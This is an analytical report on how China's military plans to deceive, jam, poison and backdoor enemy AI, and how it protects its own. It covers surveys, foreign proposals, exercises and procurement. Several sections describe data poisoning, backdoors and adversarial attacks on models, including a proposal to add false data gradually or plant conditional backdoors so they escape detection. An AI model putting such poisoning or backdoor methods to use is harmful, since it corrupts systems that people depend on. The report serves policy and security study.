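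An attacker probes a system to find out what it responds to. A force might repeatedly send a drone towards a defended coast, varying its height, speed or radar echo one at a time, and record what provokes a reaction. Armies probed human defenders in this way before there were software systems to target. Yang and Gao recall that in the Bekaa Valley in 1982, Israel used drones to trick Syrian crews into switching on their radars, then destroyed more than ten missile sites with weapons that homed in on the radar signals.

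Extracting a model's rules takes many more attempts. One of the more efficient laboratory methods that Zhang and colleagues describe needs 300 to 1,200 queries to the target model, which answers each almost at once. If every query were a flight, and a force made two a day, 300 would take five months. Each flight would also reveal much less than a laboratory query. A laboratory model often reports how confident it is, but a pilot sees only whether a radar came on or a missile left its launcher, and a human officer may have made that decision. An enemy who notices the probing can fake its reactions or hide some of the system's behaviour until wartime.

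Moving in unexpected ways needs less information, since the attacker only has to guess what the enemy's training data leave out. A program that has learned from years of ship movements may predict that a landing force will gather at certain ports and follow certain routes. If the ships leave in small groups from fishing harbours, the program may rate each group as unimportant. The attacker does not have to alter a picture or send a false signal. But manoeuvres are often rare for good reasons. The fishing harbour may have no crane, and the crews may never have practised there. Some programs also flag unusual behaviour for a person to examine, so an odd route can draw attention to the ships.

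### Hard kill and soft kill

Singer and Graham cite a 2024 PLA study of soft-kill methods without naming it. The study is almost certainly *人工智能防御技术研究与启示*, published in *Modern Defence Technology* in 2024 by Zhao Qingtian, Li Liwei and colleagues, all at the Academy of Military Science's Institute of Systems Engineering. Its abstract lists the same four methods in the same order: pollution, "reversal", backdoors and adversarial attacks. "Reversal" (逆向) probably means working backwards from a model's answers to its design or training data, since the Chinese word also appears in the term for reverse engineering.

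Zhao and colleagues discuss how to defend against an enemy's AI weapons and how to counter them. They divide the methods into "hard strikes" and "soft strikes", and end with advice on matters such as vetting applications, governing data and combining human and machine intelligence. Xiao Ziqin, Shi Yaqing and colleagues (2024) at the Army Engineering University, where Kang and Li teach, surveyed one of the four methods in more detail. Their paper, *智能软件的后门攻击及检测综述*, compares ways of planting and detecting backdoors in AI software.

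The four methods all corrupt or exploit a model. Singer and Graham use "soft kill" in a second sense for the newspaper scheme's attack on computing power, which overwhelms the enemy's computers with electromagnetic noise. Both senses fit the usual definition, disabling a system without destroying it, but a backdoor may take years to prepare, while a burst of noise requires only a transmitter.

An attacker can carry out a hard kill by bombing a data centre, or by hitting a substation or cable to cut off its electricity or data. As Singer and Graham describe the scheme, it also counts cyberattacks on data centres as hard kill, even though code that shuts a computer down may leave the machine intact. After a missile strike, the attacker can check a satellite picture to see whether the building is still standing, but an attacker who poisons data has no such feedback.

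The effect of a strike depends on where the enemy does its computing. Large models that combine intelligence reports or draft plans usually need a data centre, although the enemy may keep copies at several. A recognition model inside a drone runs on the drone's own chips and will keep finding targets after the data centre is destroyed. Destroying the centre therefore tends to slow planning and retraining more than the fighting already under way. It may also widen the war, because many data centres also serve civilians and are far from the front. Yang and Gao worry that operations against drones can also easily escalate a war.

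Soft kill by overload exploits the limit on how much a system can process at once. An air-defence computer keeps a track for each object it follows, which is a record of position and movement built from successive sensor readings. A computer that can process 200 tracks a second might face 50 real aircraft and missiles and 450 false ones. If it picks tracks at random, it processes 40 per cent of them, including on average 20 of the 50 real ones.

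The computer picks again a second later, so the other 30 do not stay hidden. On average, it picks a given missile on the second or third attempt, about one and a half seconds later than it would without the false tracks. That delay hardly matters against a slow drone, but a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers a kilometre and a half in that time. An interceptor also needs regular updates on its target, and these would arrive every two and a half seconds instead of every second.

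A real system would choose which tracks to process rather than pick at random. If a quick check on speed and direction eliminated 300 of the 450 false tracks, the computer could process all 200 that remained, including the 50 real ones. The attacker therefore needs many false tracks that also look dangerous. If 200 of them seem more urgent than any real missile, a computer that handles the most urgent tracks first will process no real ones, which is worse than picking at random.

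Chinese writers expect AI to help produce such false tracks. Chinascope's *People’s Daily: AI Revolutionizes Electronic Warfare* (2026), an English summary of an article on the Party newspaper's website, describes software that generates realistic false targets to mislead an enemy's radar, communications and guidance systems at once. The article also claims that AI can interpret an unfamiliar radar signal in seconds, while older equipment that relies on a stored library of threats may take hours. The summary gives no test results, but if the claim is true, jamming crews could imitate a new radar's echoes during the battle in which they first encounter it.

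The figure of 200 tracks a second is there only to make the arithmetic easy. A modern processor can handle far more, and a defender can add processors more cheaply than radars or missiles. In practice, false targets are more likely to exhaust the time a radar can spend looking in each direction, the stock of interceptors, or the attention of the officers who must decide what to shoot at.

### Jamming drones and swarms

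A remotely piloted drone needs one radio link to receive its operator's commands and another to send back video, and it usually navigates by satellite. A jammer may attack any of these three signals. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer one kilometre from the drone reaches it 100 times as strongly as an equally powerful operator's transmitter ten kilometres away. The video link is harder to jam from the same spot because its receiver is beside the operator, ten times as far from the jammer as the drone is. Satellite navigation signals are easy to drown out because they are very faint by the time they arrive from orbit. A more ambitious attacker can imitate them to lead the drone off course.

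Radio engineers have long used frequency hopping to resist jamming. The operator's radio and the drone's switch together among many channels in a secret order, so the jammer has to spread its power across all of them. With 100 channels, each receives a hundredth of the power, which cancels the hundredfold advantage in the example. The article that Chinascope summarises recommends frequency hopping and spare communication links. Jammers can also disrupt friendly radios, and the enemy can use a powerful transmitter's signal to locate and target it.

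Swarms add a third kind of link, between the drones themselves. In some designs, a single leader assigns the targets, and jamming or shooting down the leader leaves the others without new instructions. In others, each drone exchanges information with its neighbours. Jamming may then split the swarm into groups that cannot communicate with one another, so that two groups attack the same ship and leave another untouched. The drones and their warheads still work, but the swarm loses much of the benefit of its numbers.

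In 2021 Yang and Gao recommended breaking up the drone swarm, wrecking its network and cutting its links (破群、毁网、断链) by attacking motherships, individual drones and the nodes that connect them. They listed ordinary air defences, lasers, high-power microwaves and electromagnetic interference as tools, and already called for drones that fight other drones. They considered unmanned warfare still fairly primitive, and expected crewed and uncrewed forces working together to remain the most effective combination for a long time. They saw cost as the defender's great problem, because an attacker can send cheap drones from an unknown direction while the defender has to keep a network of sensors and weapons ready.

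The subject became more urgent over the next four years. In the South China Morning Post's *How China’s military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields of the future* (2025), Lyle Goldstein, who directed the China initiative at Brown University's Watson Institute, names two "wake-up calls" for the PLA, the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan. That plan would fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if China invaded. By then, PLA commentators were treating both the software and the radio links of enemy drones as targets. Singer and Graham found them describing a contest of algorithm against algorithm, in which a force scrambles the signals that guide a swarm and also studies how its software makes decisions.

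Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), scholars at the National Defense University, made similar forecasts for 2026 in *多国动作频频，无人作战力量强势崛起？*, a January article in *Science and Technology Daily*. They predicted that defence against drones would move from passive interception to active defence, that drones would routinely fight drones, that the contest between algorithms would matter more, and that lasers and microwave weapons would mature. Their example of the new approach is the American Merops system, which uses AI to recognise and lock on to a drone. Such a system is itself open to decoys and adversarial examples, so the defender shares some of the attacker's weaknesses.

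Confidence in jamming seems to have declined. In an October *PLA Daily* article, *怎么看加快先进战斗力建设*, Long Xingang, Yin Yanxi and Sun Chan (2026) praised Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone for getting past American defences repeatedly. They say it did so because it is small, hard to identify and resistant to jamming. They put its price at 20,000 to 50,000 dollars, against up to four million for a Patriot interceptor, or 80 to 200 times as much. They do not say what share of the drones got through, so readers cannot tell from the prices alone which side had the advantage.

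Later that month the newspaper printed *关注无人精确毁伤作战*, in which Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng (2026) propose that the PLA have a swarm of many cheap drones, with spare links and no single drone it can't do without. If the enemy destroyed some of the drones or cut a link, the rest would fill the gaps, reorganise and keep attacking, with less need for orders from the rear. The swarm would also use decoys to tie down the enemy and exhaust its defences. Wang and Yan report no trial in which a swarm did any of this under jamming.

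Meanwhile, the newspaper was telling ordinary soldiers to prepare for drones. Its July article *重视反无人“三打三防”训练* (2026) adapts an old PLA training formula, "three strikes and three defences", which originally meant striking tanks, aircraft and airborne troops and defending against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *反无人机训练成为步兵“必修课”* (2026), from November, calls counter-drone training a "required course" for infantry and shows a unit's designated counter-drone soldier reacting to an "enemy" drone among the trees.

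A few articles by different authors can't show how opinion across the PLA has changed, and much of the 2026 advice had already appeared in 2021. The clearest addition is the interest in how an enemy's software makes decisions. This interest is practical because jamming can stop a drone that needs its pilot, but a swarm like the one Wang and Yan propose would have to be shot down or deceived.

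## Protecting China's own military AI

If the PLA comes to rely on AI, it will be vulnerable to the same attacks its scholars propose using on others. Chinese officers and engineers have written about this danger for years, and foreign researchers have surveyed their articles several times. The surveys of articles written before 2023 are now out of date, because those articles predate the general use of large language models.

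### Surveys of Chinese worries

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, the first of two surveys by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence-industry engineers and academics at leading universities. The researchers assessed each article's claims about AI's effect on military strength and on strategic stability, roughly the chance that nuclear-armed rivals can avoid going to war by mistake.

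*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) is CSET's second survey. Bresnick searched a Chinese database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI terms with words such as "weapon" and "deterrence", read 130 of them, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA staff wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career in China, Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness. This picks up complaints that writers dared not make directly, but it probably overstates the problem a little, since an engineer can recommend a better sensor without thinking the present one is bad.

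For the RAND survey, Wang and colleagues collected more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. They drew the research papers from 16 journals that the PLA runs or that its researchers often publish in, adding journals as they went. They could read only the abstracts of some papers. They focused mainly on how AI might speed up the kill chain, and one chapter covers its weaknesses.

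| Worry | Articles of 2016–2020 | Articles of 2020–2022 | Articles of 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Reliance on AI leaves systems open to them | Networks trained on too little data are easily fooled | Fake signals, maps and videos, with no mention of adversarial examples by name |
| Cyber weakness | Threat to command systems | Altered algorithms, contaminated training data, undetected intruders | Backdoors and malicious code |
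| Data | Limited access | No combat data, poor records, little sharing | Scarce and badly integrated, including under water and in air combat |
| Trust | Risk of miscalculation and escalation | Systems nobody can explain, predict or fully control | Invented answers, narrowed views, errors no human would make |

The complaint about data appears in all three periods. The worries about trust changed more, partly because of large language models. By 2025 PLA authors were warning about "hallucinations", false statements that these models produce fluently, and "information cocoons", in which officers come to look only at what the software selects for them. The change had begun by 2023. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* printed that year, 132 of which mentioned intelligentization.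 Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found authors warning that an enemy could contaminate ChatGPT's training data, and that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects missing from that data.

Two other differences may come from how the researchers chose their articles. Both CSET surveys found that many authors feared AI would cause or escalate wars, while Wang and colleagues found little on escalation. But Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which were bound to bring up such articles, whereas RAND read engineering journals. Interest in adversarial examples did not die out either, since the paper by Lu, Huang and Peng on such attacks against military data dates from 2024, within RAND's period.

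None of the surveys can show how common these fears are in the PLA. The 59 articles are 45 per cent of the 130 that Bresnick read, but they include only those that discussed obstacles, and censorship may have removed others.

### What the authors fear

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so the PLA has almost no records of modern combat to train models on. Authors in Bresnick's sample doubted that exercises could make up for this, because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. They did not expect a war to produce clean data either. When both sides are hiding and deceiving, nobody can be sure enough of what a sensor has recorded to label it with confidence. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that part of the PLA's existing data was still on paper, which introduced errors and prevented other units from training their systems on it.

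A shortage of training data also makes a model easier to attack. A network trained on a few hundred pictures of a ship, all taken in good weather, has little chance to learn which features matter, and an enemy can exploit any wrong ones it picked up. The PLA is not alone in this, since no navy has recent data from a large war at sea. More recent articles describe the gaps more exactly. In those that Wang and colleagues read, one author attributes the shortage of underwater data to the limits of sensors and a lack of existing datasets, and others warn that there may be too little real data on situations such as complex air combat.

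The fear of backdoors comes partly from uncertainty about whether an enemy is already inside a force's networks. Some writers Bresnick read argued that a force cannot know this, and so cannot fully trust what its AI reports. They added that the more data an army collects, the harder that data is to protect. They cited a 2011 cyberattack that affected US Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and concluded from it that even the most advanced military can't keep intruders out.

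RAND's evidence that the PLA worries about backdoors in AI is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues cite a paper whose title is about using deep learning to analyse the behaviour of users and devices on a network, a common way to catch intruders. Better evidence comes from the survey by Xiao and colleagues, who describe backdoors as a serious threat because an attacker can use functions hidden in AI software to steal data or control what the software does.

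In their article on fake signals, maps and videos, which the news agency Xinhua published in December 2024, Zeng and Li argue that AI may only change the nature of the fog of war, the uncertainty in which commanders have always had to make decisions. Many officers hope AI will clear it away. Without AI, a commander at least knows that half the map is blank. If software fills in the blanks, partly with false information from an enemy, the commander sees a complete map and has less reason to send out a patrol to check. Takagi found a similar concern in the *PLA Daily* articles of 2023, some of which warned that enemy camouflage and deception would mix false data with true and cause AI to learn the wrong lessons.

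Attacks on power stations and computing centres, which Kang and Li discuss in their *PLA Daily* article, require no knowledge of AI. They would hurt China more if it could not easily replace what it lost. In the articles from 2016 to 2020, CSET found that the PLA was short of the high-end processors needed to develop and run advanced neural networks. Spreading computers over many sites would protect them, but the sites would then depend on communication links. Authors in Bresnick's sample complained that those links were too slow for drone video, and that sending data from a platform to a processing centre in real time was often "impossible".

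### Foreign proposals to poison Chinese AI

Writers in the United States and Taiwan have publicly proposed much of what Chinese military writers fear. In March 2025, the same month C4ISRNET printed its call for AI countermeasures, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, published *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025). The article recommends planting false indicators in public sources and online, so that PLA models that collect data from around the world learn from them. It also advises American and allied forces to manoeuvre unpredictably, so that Chinese planning software becomes unreliable and commanders with no experience of modern war have to rely on their own judgement.

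In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute in June 2025, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti proposes that the United States secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia in peacetime. It would do so under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal presidential finding and notice to Congress for covert action. Conti considers a recruited insider, such as one of the rival's AI engineers, the surest way to get false data into a model, but also the most difficult and dangerous. Other routes are laboratories, universities and military contractors. Because sudden changes are easier to detect, Conti recommends adding the false data gradually or using it to create a backdoor that works only under chosen conditions.

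Conti cautions that poisoned pictures would only make a model more likely to misidentify American equipment, not guarantee it. An enemy might keep using a damaged system and blame the United States if it killed civilians. Rivals could also retaliate, and Conti thinks America is particularly exposed because its armed forces and their suppliers use open-source, commercial and foreign data. The institute is part of the US Military Academy at West Point, but Conti was a graduate student at the Army's law school at the time and wrote in a personal capacity.

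Taiwan's proposal came a year later, in its navy's academic journal. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, 張 (2026), a retired army colonel, worries about Chinese software that estimates where hidden ships are. Taiwan's navy plans to survive a first attack by dispersing and concealing its vessels, but a Chinese program that has learned from years of observation how those vessels behave may be able to work out their probable positions even when jamming has blinded China's radars and satellites. 張 recommends that the navy build electronic equipment to produce consistent false heat, sound and radio signals, and feed the PLA wrong or contradictory data. Camouflage that changes with its surroundings would interfere with image recognition and with the comparison of readings from several sensors.

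張 expects the false data to cause misjudgement or "overfitting", where a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere, but the article doesn't distinguish between the two effects. False signals sent during a battle can cause misjudgement at once, but they can cause overfitting only if the PLA later trains a model on what it recorded. To cause overfitting, Taiwan would have to transmit in peacetime, when Chinese ships and aircraft are collecting data and the PLA has time to check it.

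These are individuals' opinions, and they do not show that anyone has poisoned a Chinese military model. They also came too late to have caused the Chinese fears, since Bresnick's articles from 2020 to 2022 already mention contaminated training data. But a Chinese officer who reads foreign military journals now has good reason to take the danger seriously.

### Remedies and how far they have got

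*Research on method and architecture for defense assessment of artificial intelligence backdoors* (Xie Tian 谢天, Li Qiang 李强 and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common standard for comparing defences against backdoors. According to its abstract, researchers had been judging their methods by different measures. Wang and colleagues describe the work as a framework from the PLA's Army Research Institute for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are, but the abstract does not mention assessing the PLA's systems. The paper comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the innovation centre of PLA Unit 32178 in Beijing. The unit may belong to the Army Research Institute, since PLA units often publish under numbers.

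The framework covers defences at two levels. Some look for poisoned examples in the training data, and the main measure for these is accuracy, the share of examples they classify correctly. Others examine or repair the finished model, and the main measures for these include the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor still works. If a model misclassifies 190 of 200 pictures containing the trigger before repair and only 10 afterwards, the rate has fallen from 95 to 5 per cent. A tester would also have to check that the repaired model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, because a repair that ruined the model could lower the rate too.

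Accuracy can mislead when poison is rare. In a set of 10,000 pictures of which 100 are poisoned, a detector that flags nothing is 99 per cent accurate. A detector that finds 90 of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 50 clean ones is much more useful, but its accuracy is only 99.4 per cent. The defender needs to know how many poisoned pictures remain, which is 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. The poisoning experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues suggests that this number matters more than the poisoned share of the data. Xie and colleagues report that their framework effectively measured how well different defences performed, so it is a tested research method, but nothing in the abstract suggests that the PLA requires its use.

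Detection of malicious code is at an earlier stage, at least in the evidence RAND offers. Judging by its title, the paper that Wang and colleagues cite is a survey of ways to detect malware with deep learning, part of a large field that uses AI to protect ordinary computers. Such tools could keep an intruder out of the machines that hold a model, but a backdoor learned from poisoned pictures contains no malicious program for a scanner to find, only numbers that look like the model's other numbers. RAND's bibliography also lists a 2025 paper on using a neural network to recognise false satellite-navigation signals, but there is no sign in RAND's survey that the PLA has adopted this method.

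Authors propose two ways to deal with the shortage of data. One is to produce more, by collecting it in more varied conditions or by generating synthetic data in a simulation. The other is to use less, for example by taking a model trained on a related task and adjusting it with a few new examples. Researchers have developed methods of both kinds. One paper in RAND's sample, from the *Journal of Air Force Engineering University*, is about recognising targets in radar images when few samples exist. Synthetic data are safer in that no enemy supplied them, but an enemy who got into the simulator could corrupt everything it produced.

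Better data tracking would help engineers find out who had handled a suspicious example and which models had been trained on it. Some writers in Bresnick's sample said the PLA was bad at tracking its data and at telling its own organisations and suppliers what data existed. They called for common standards for collecting, using and managing data. Others recommended "zero-trust" networks, which check every user and device even inside the organisation, and blockchain, a shared record in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes can be detected. Blockchain can prove that nobody has changed a label since an engineer entered it, but not that the label was right. These were all proposals, and the complaint about missing standards suggests that few rules were in force by 2022. Conti writes that China and Russia are already developing ways to check their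 data, but names no Chinese programme.

In red-team testing, a military's own people play the enemy and try to break a system before the real enemy does. For military AI, they might plant false training pictures, or paint a vehicle to fool a recognition model, and see whether the crew notices. The Chinese writers in Bresnick's survey discuss testing more generally. They want standard collections of test data for AI-guided missiles, special sites for testing uncrewed equipment, and tests of every component before engineers connect it to others. A drone that works alone, for instance, must also be tested as part of its swarm. They admit that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation, that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that the PLA lacks agreed standards for them. Neither Bresnick nor RAND's chapter on vulnerabilities describes a PLA programme that adds red-team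 testing to these trials.

Besides these technical measures, authors propose training commanders to question AI output. Neither Bresnick nor Wang and colleagues cite a PLA regulation that makes any of the measures compulsory. Such regulations may exist in secret, and a military with a good way to protect its models would be unwise to publish it. The open record consists mostly of proposals, and some methods that researchers have tested on their own data.

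### Simulation as a substitute for war

Foreign critics of the PLA emphasise that synthetic data carry their own risk. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that China uses AI and simulated battles to replace the combat experience it lacks, and that simulations leave out the chaos of real war. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, simulation is meant both to train troops who have never fought and to supply data for a future "command brain", an AI that would help to direct battles. The officers and the software would then both learn any mistake in the simulation, so the officers would be less likely to catch the software's errors.

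Running more simulations does not correct a wrong assumption. Programmers might assume that a missile will hit 60 per cent of the time, when in war it would hit 30 per cent. After 100 simulated shots, a program's estimate of the hit rate will usually be within ten points of 60, and after 10,000 shots within one point. The estimate becomes more precise but remains about 30 points too high. An enemy who knows the assumption can plan around it without tampering with any computers. 張 makes the related point that Chinese models may overfit to virtual battles because they lack combat data.

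Critics also believe that politics distorts the data. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, intelligence officers hesitate to contradict their leaders, so models trained on their reports may overestimate the PLA's strength. An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force argues that purges of senior officers have weakened command and increased China's reliance on AI, while political pressure spoils the data. If 40 of 100 exercises go badly and units report half of those as successes, the records will show 80 successes instead of 60. Tracking tools would not detect the false reports, because authorised people submit them through the proper channels.

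The mechanism is plausible, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute gives no example of a Chinese model trained on falsified reports. It infers the problem from how authoritarian governments work and from Russia's miscalculations in Ukraine. Some bad news does get published in China, such as the complaint from the Dalian Naval Academy about paper records. Chinese authors had also raised much of the criticism of simulation themselves. Several in Bresnick's sample wrote that simulations are slow and expensive, and that the conditions of a future battle will probably differ considerably from those a model was trained in.

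Other PLA writers are more optimistic. Some of the *PLA Daily* authors whom Takagi read in 2023 argued that AI may not need human experience of war at all. They cited AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly from human games, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself and beat AlphaGo. They reasoned that an AI could likewise learn to predict future wars without studying past ones. Their argument predates the criticisms of 2025, but it is the closest thing to a Chinese defence of simulation in these sources.

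The comparison holds only partly, because the rules of Go are known and never change, so every game AlphaZero practiced was a real game of Go. A military simulator relies on guesses about how far a sensor can see in haze, how long a frightened crew takes to reload, and what the enemy has kept secret. Self-play can discover valuable tactics that no officer has thought of, but they are tactics for the simulated war. Chinese wargaming contests add some human variety, though their players also fight by the simulator's rules. 張 reports that the national competition, held for the ninth time in 2025, collects unorthodox tactics from civilians and ordinary soldiers, and that developers use them to train AI.

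## What exercises and purchases show

Field exercises are the best public evidence of whether Chinese units practise what military scholars recommend. They test decoys and camouflage on real sensors, in real weather and against opponents who are trying to win, conditions that no simulator fully reproduces. The PLA's requests to industry are less direct evidence of what its units expect to need.

### The trap at Zhurihe

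Zhurihe, in Inner Mongolia, is the PLA's best-known training ground. In Chinese exercises the home side is Red, after the Red Army from which the PLA descends, and the enemy is Blue. The PLA has had units play the enemy in some form since 1975, according to T2COM (2026), the US Army's training and transformation command, but it formed new full-time units for the job in 2014 and has used them far more since. *The Wolves of Zhurihe* (Li, 2015) describes the 2014 exercises as different from earlier ones in scale, intensity and the kind of opponent the visiting units faced.

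Singer and Graham open their article with a night exercise there. Blue fired in waves at what it took to be Red's artillery, and smoke rose from the batteries. Blue then began to move its own guns to avoid return fire, but the exercise controllers stopped the fight and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. Red's commander explained that he had scattered decoy guns over the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. By shooting at them, Blue had revealed the positions of its own guns. Singer and Graham don't explain how Red located those guns. Armies commonly use radar that tracks a shell in flight and traces its path back to the gun, and Red probably had such a radar ready before the first shot.

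The exercise is relevant to AI only because Singer and Graham write that the decoys fooled Blue's "AI-assisted targeting". They do not date the exercise or say what the AI did. It might have picked out guns in drone pictures, or it might only have assigned batteries to targets that people had already chosen, in which case the decoys fooled the people. Singer and Graham quote Red's commander only on the decoys, so the claim about AI rests on these two American authors alone and may be their own reading of an ordinary deception exercise.

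A US Army unit has used the same trick in an exercise. *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery In Recent Army Exercise*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, reports that the unit used inflatable guns and transmitters sending false signals to lure its opponents into attacking and revealing their positions. TWZ drew a lesson from this about electronic warfare. The trick works on any enemy that shoots at what its sensors show, whether or not it uses AI.

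Little can be learned about the software from the result of such an exercise. Suppose Blue's program marks 40 of 60 decoys as guns, Blue's officers approve 30 of those as targets, and Blue fires at them. Blue might have fired at the same 30 without any program, or if the program had rejected every decoy and the officers had overruled it because they could hear Red's radios. To find out whether the decoys fooled the AI, Blue would have to save the program's answers before any officer saw them and compare them with what was on the ground. Singer and Graham mention no such record from Zhurihe.

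### Camouflage drills

*PLA Daily* published several detailed reports on deception training in 2026. In the August report *一群“伪装兵”的真情述说*, Zhu Jun, Liao Xiaobin and Ni Xinlei (2026) follow an army brigade's camouflage detachment, which hides real positions and builds false ones. Its soldiers are frank about their failures. Liu Meng, a senior sergeant, once helped cover a position with white smoke from dozens of old smoke pots. The detachment thought it had done well until the exercise controllers showed pictures from an infrared reconnaissance aircraft, in which the command post, the warm engines and the soldiers' bodies were clearly visible.

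Another sergeant, Tan Xuhu, remembers building a false artillery position that the controllers recognised as fake at a glance. The soldiers had not known how far apart real guns stand, where a battery keeps its ammunition or how its crews lay out their shelters. They have since studied how other branches deploy, and the size, shape and radar features of those branches' equipment. The controllers knew how a battery works and saw that the arrangement made no sense, but their verdict does not show whether the position would have fooled a machine. A model that recognises guns one at a time could have classified each dummy as a real gun, but one that had learned the usual layout of a battery might also have detected the fake.

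The same feature also describes successes. Lieutenant Colonel Zhao Lu, who moved to the detachment from a reconnaissance post, recounts an exercise in which the detachment used new technology to fake a large concentration of troops in a secondary direction, which tied down the "enemy" reconnaissance force. Zhao does not say what the technology was. On another occasion the soldiers worked for 33 hours to hide a command post and several vehicles in a forest, then checked the result with an infrared camera on a drone and could not tell the site from its surroundings.

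Infrared had been exposing Chinese troops for years. In January 2021, *PLA Daily* reported that a gun crew in the Northern Theatre Command had failed a camouflage test it had always passed. The examiners had previously used ordinary drone photographs, but this time they used infrared, which showed the gun's engine through the net. Until then, the test had stayed the same while reconnaissance improved, so high marks had come to mean less. The crew had relied on a quick-fitting camouflage frame, invented in its brigade, that had hidden the guns in an exercise four years earlier. Finding a remedy took a month of trials.

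A report from September 2026, *练得咋样，用“敌人的眼睛”看一看*, describes a similar gap in a motor transport regiment. Wan Ren, Pi Bowen and Sun Xingwei (2026) write that before a camouflage test, one of the regiment's units watched drone footage of its own practice run. The footage showed glare from a headlamp cover, a tarpaulin lifting in the wind and wheel tracks through the mud. The unit would not have lost marks for any of these. It won the test in less than half the time allowed, but still found two details to correct when it looked again from a reconnaissance unit's point of view. The regiment has since adopted the method in all its units.

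The reporters describe people watching a screen. None of them mentions the opposing side using AI, or anyone trying to deceive or jam it, and there seems to be no clear public account of a Chinese exercise in 2025 or 2026 in which anyone did. The regiment could make looking through "the enemy's eyes", in the headline's phrase, a good way to prepare for an enemy with AI just by running its drone footage through a recognition model as well as showing it to soldiers.

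The newspaper's choice of stories also limits what they can prove. It does print failures, but in these reports every failure leads to a correction and then to a better result. A unit that kept failing may be less likely to be reported. A television crew that filmed live firing at Zhurihe described a milder form of selection. In *朱日和练兵：镜头内外的故事*, Li Ziyi, Liu Yiyi and Yu Bo (2026) call the finished programme a condensed version of selected material and say that the fullest picture of the training lay outside the frame. The only cut scene they mention is a harmless conversation among soldiers, dropped for length. Their account still includes mistakes, such as a gunner who kept forgetting the closing word of his orders. Most readers of such reports cannot know what else the editors left out.

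Even a complete record of an exercise would leave doubt about whether the same deception would work in war. Blue's soldiers, sensors and software are Chinese, so fooling them does not show that the same decoys would fool an American model. Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei (2026) write in *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争*, a November *PLA Daily* article, that a force can rarely get much accurate, detailed data on its opponent in peacetime. They expect such data to become plentiful once fighting starts, and imagine aircraft sharing what they have learned with others within minutes, so that a new trick soon stops working. At Zhurihe the controllers stopped the exercise after the trick had worked once, so nobody learned whether Blue would have fallen for it again.

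### Training to see through decoys

Singer and Graham offer further evidence that the PLA is acting on its counter-AI ideas. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its target-identification drills, and its pilots had to tell them apart. The training is useful because it makes pilots more likely to notice when software has mistaken a dummy for a tank, but Singer and Graham do not say that the drills used recognition software. The drills also took place 21 months before *PLA Daily* printed Kang and Li's article, so the regiment cannot have been following it.

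Singer and Graham also report that air-defence training now prioritises aircraft that approach at very low altitude, where the ground and buildings make them hard to detect. Chinese studies describe this fight as one of decoys and false signatures against AI-aided recognition. Singer and Graham do not report how well such recognition has performed in training.

The 2024 study of acoustic decoys deals more directly with a machine's judgement. A ship can defend itself against a weapon that follows sound by towing or launching a decoy that imitates its noise. The study sets out a framework by which an unmanned underwater vehicle could recognise such a decoy, ignore it and continue towards the ship. The vehicle could, for example, check how spread out the noise is and how fast its source is moving. A ship's sounds come from several places along its hull, while a small decoy's come from closer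 to a single point, and a drifting decoy cannot keep up with a ship doing 20 knots. A better decoy would copy these features too, and the vehicle's designers would then need to find others.

This is research on paper, and Singer and Graham do not mention a trial at sea. But it fits what the PLA has tried to buy. In 2023 and 2024, Chinese military units asked companies for AI that recognises underwater targets by sound and for data processing that helps torpedoes home in on them.

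### What the PLA has asked companies to supply

Those requests come from *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET report by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) that is the fullest public study of the PLA's purchasing in this field. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. A request for proposals is a notice in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find the AI-related notices, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves. They looked for notices about command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

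Several kinds of request bear on deception and jamming.

| Subject | What the PLA asked for | What it would act on |
|---|---|---|
| Making deepfakes | A searchable library of false samples in at least ten languages, with software to replace faces in videos and create synthetic scenes | Mainly people |
| Detecting deepfakes | Four detection models and three sets of test data | False pictures and videos |
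| Seeing through camouflage | Recognition of camouflaged personnel, and ways for missiles to tell targets from background clutter | An enemy's concealment |
| Jamming | A library of interference algorithms, tools to disrupt satellite communications, and algorithms to resist enemy jamming | Radio links |
| Deceiving intruders | A cyber defence platform with "honeypots", false systems that lure attackers so that defenders can study them | Hackers and their software |
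| Finding drones | Cameras that detect people and small drones more than three kilometres away | Drones near a base |

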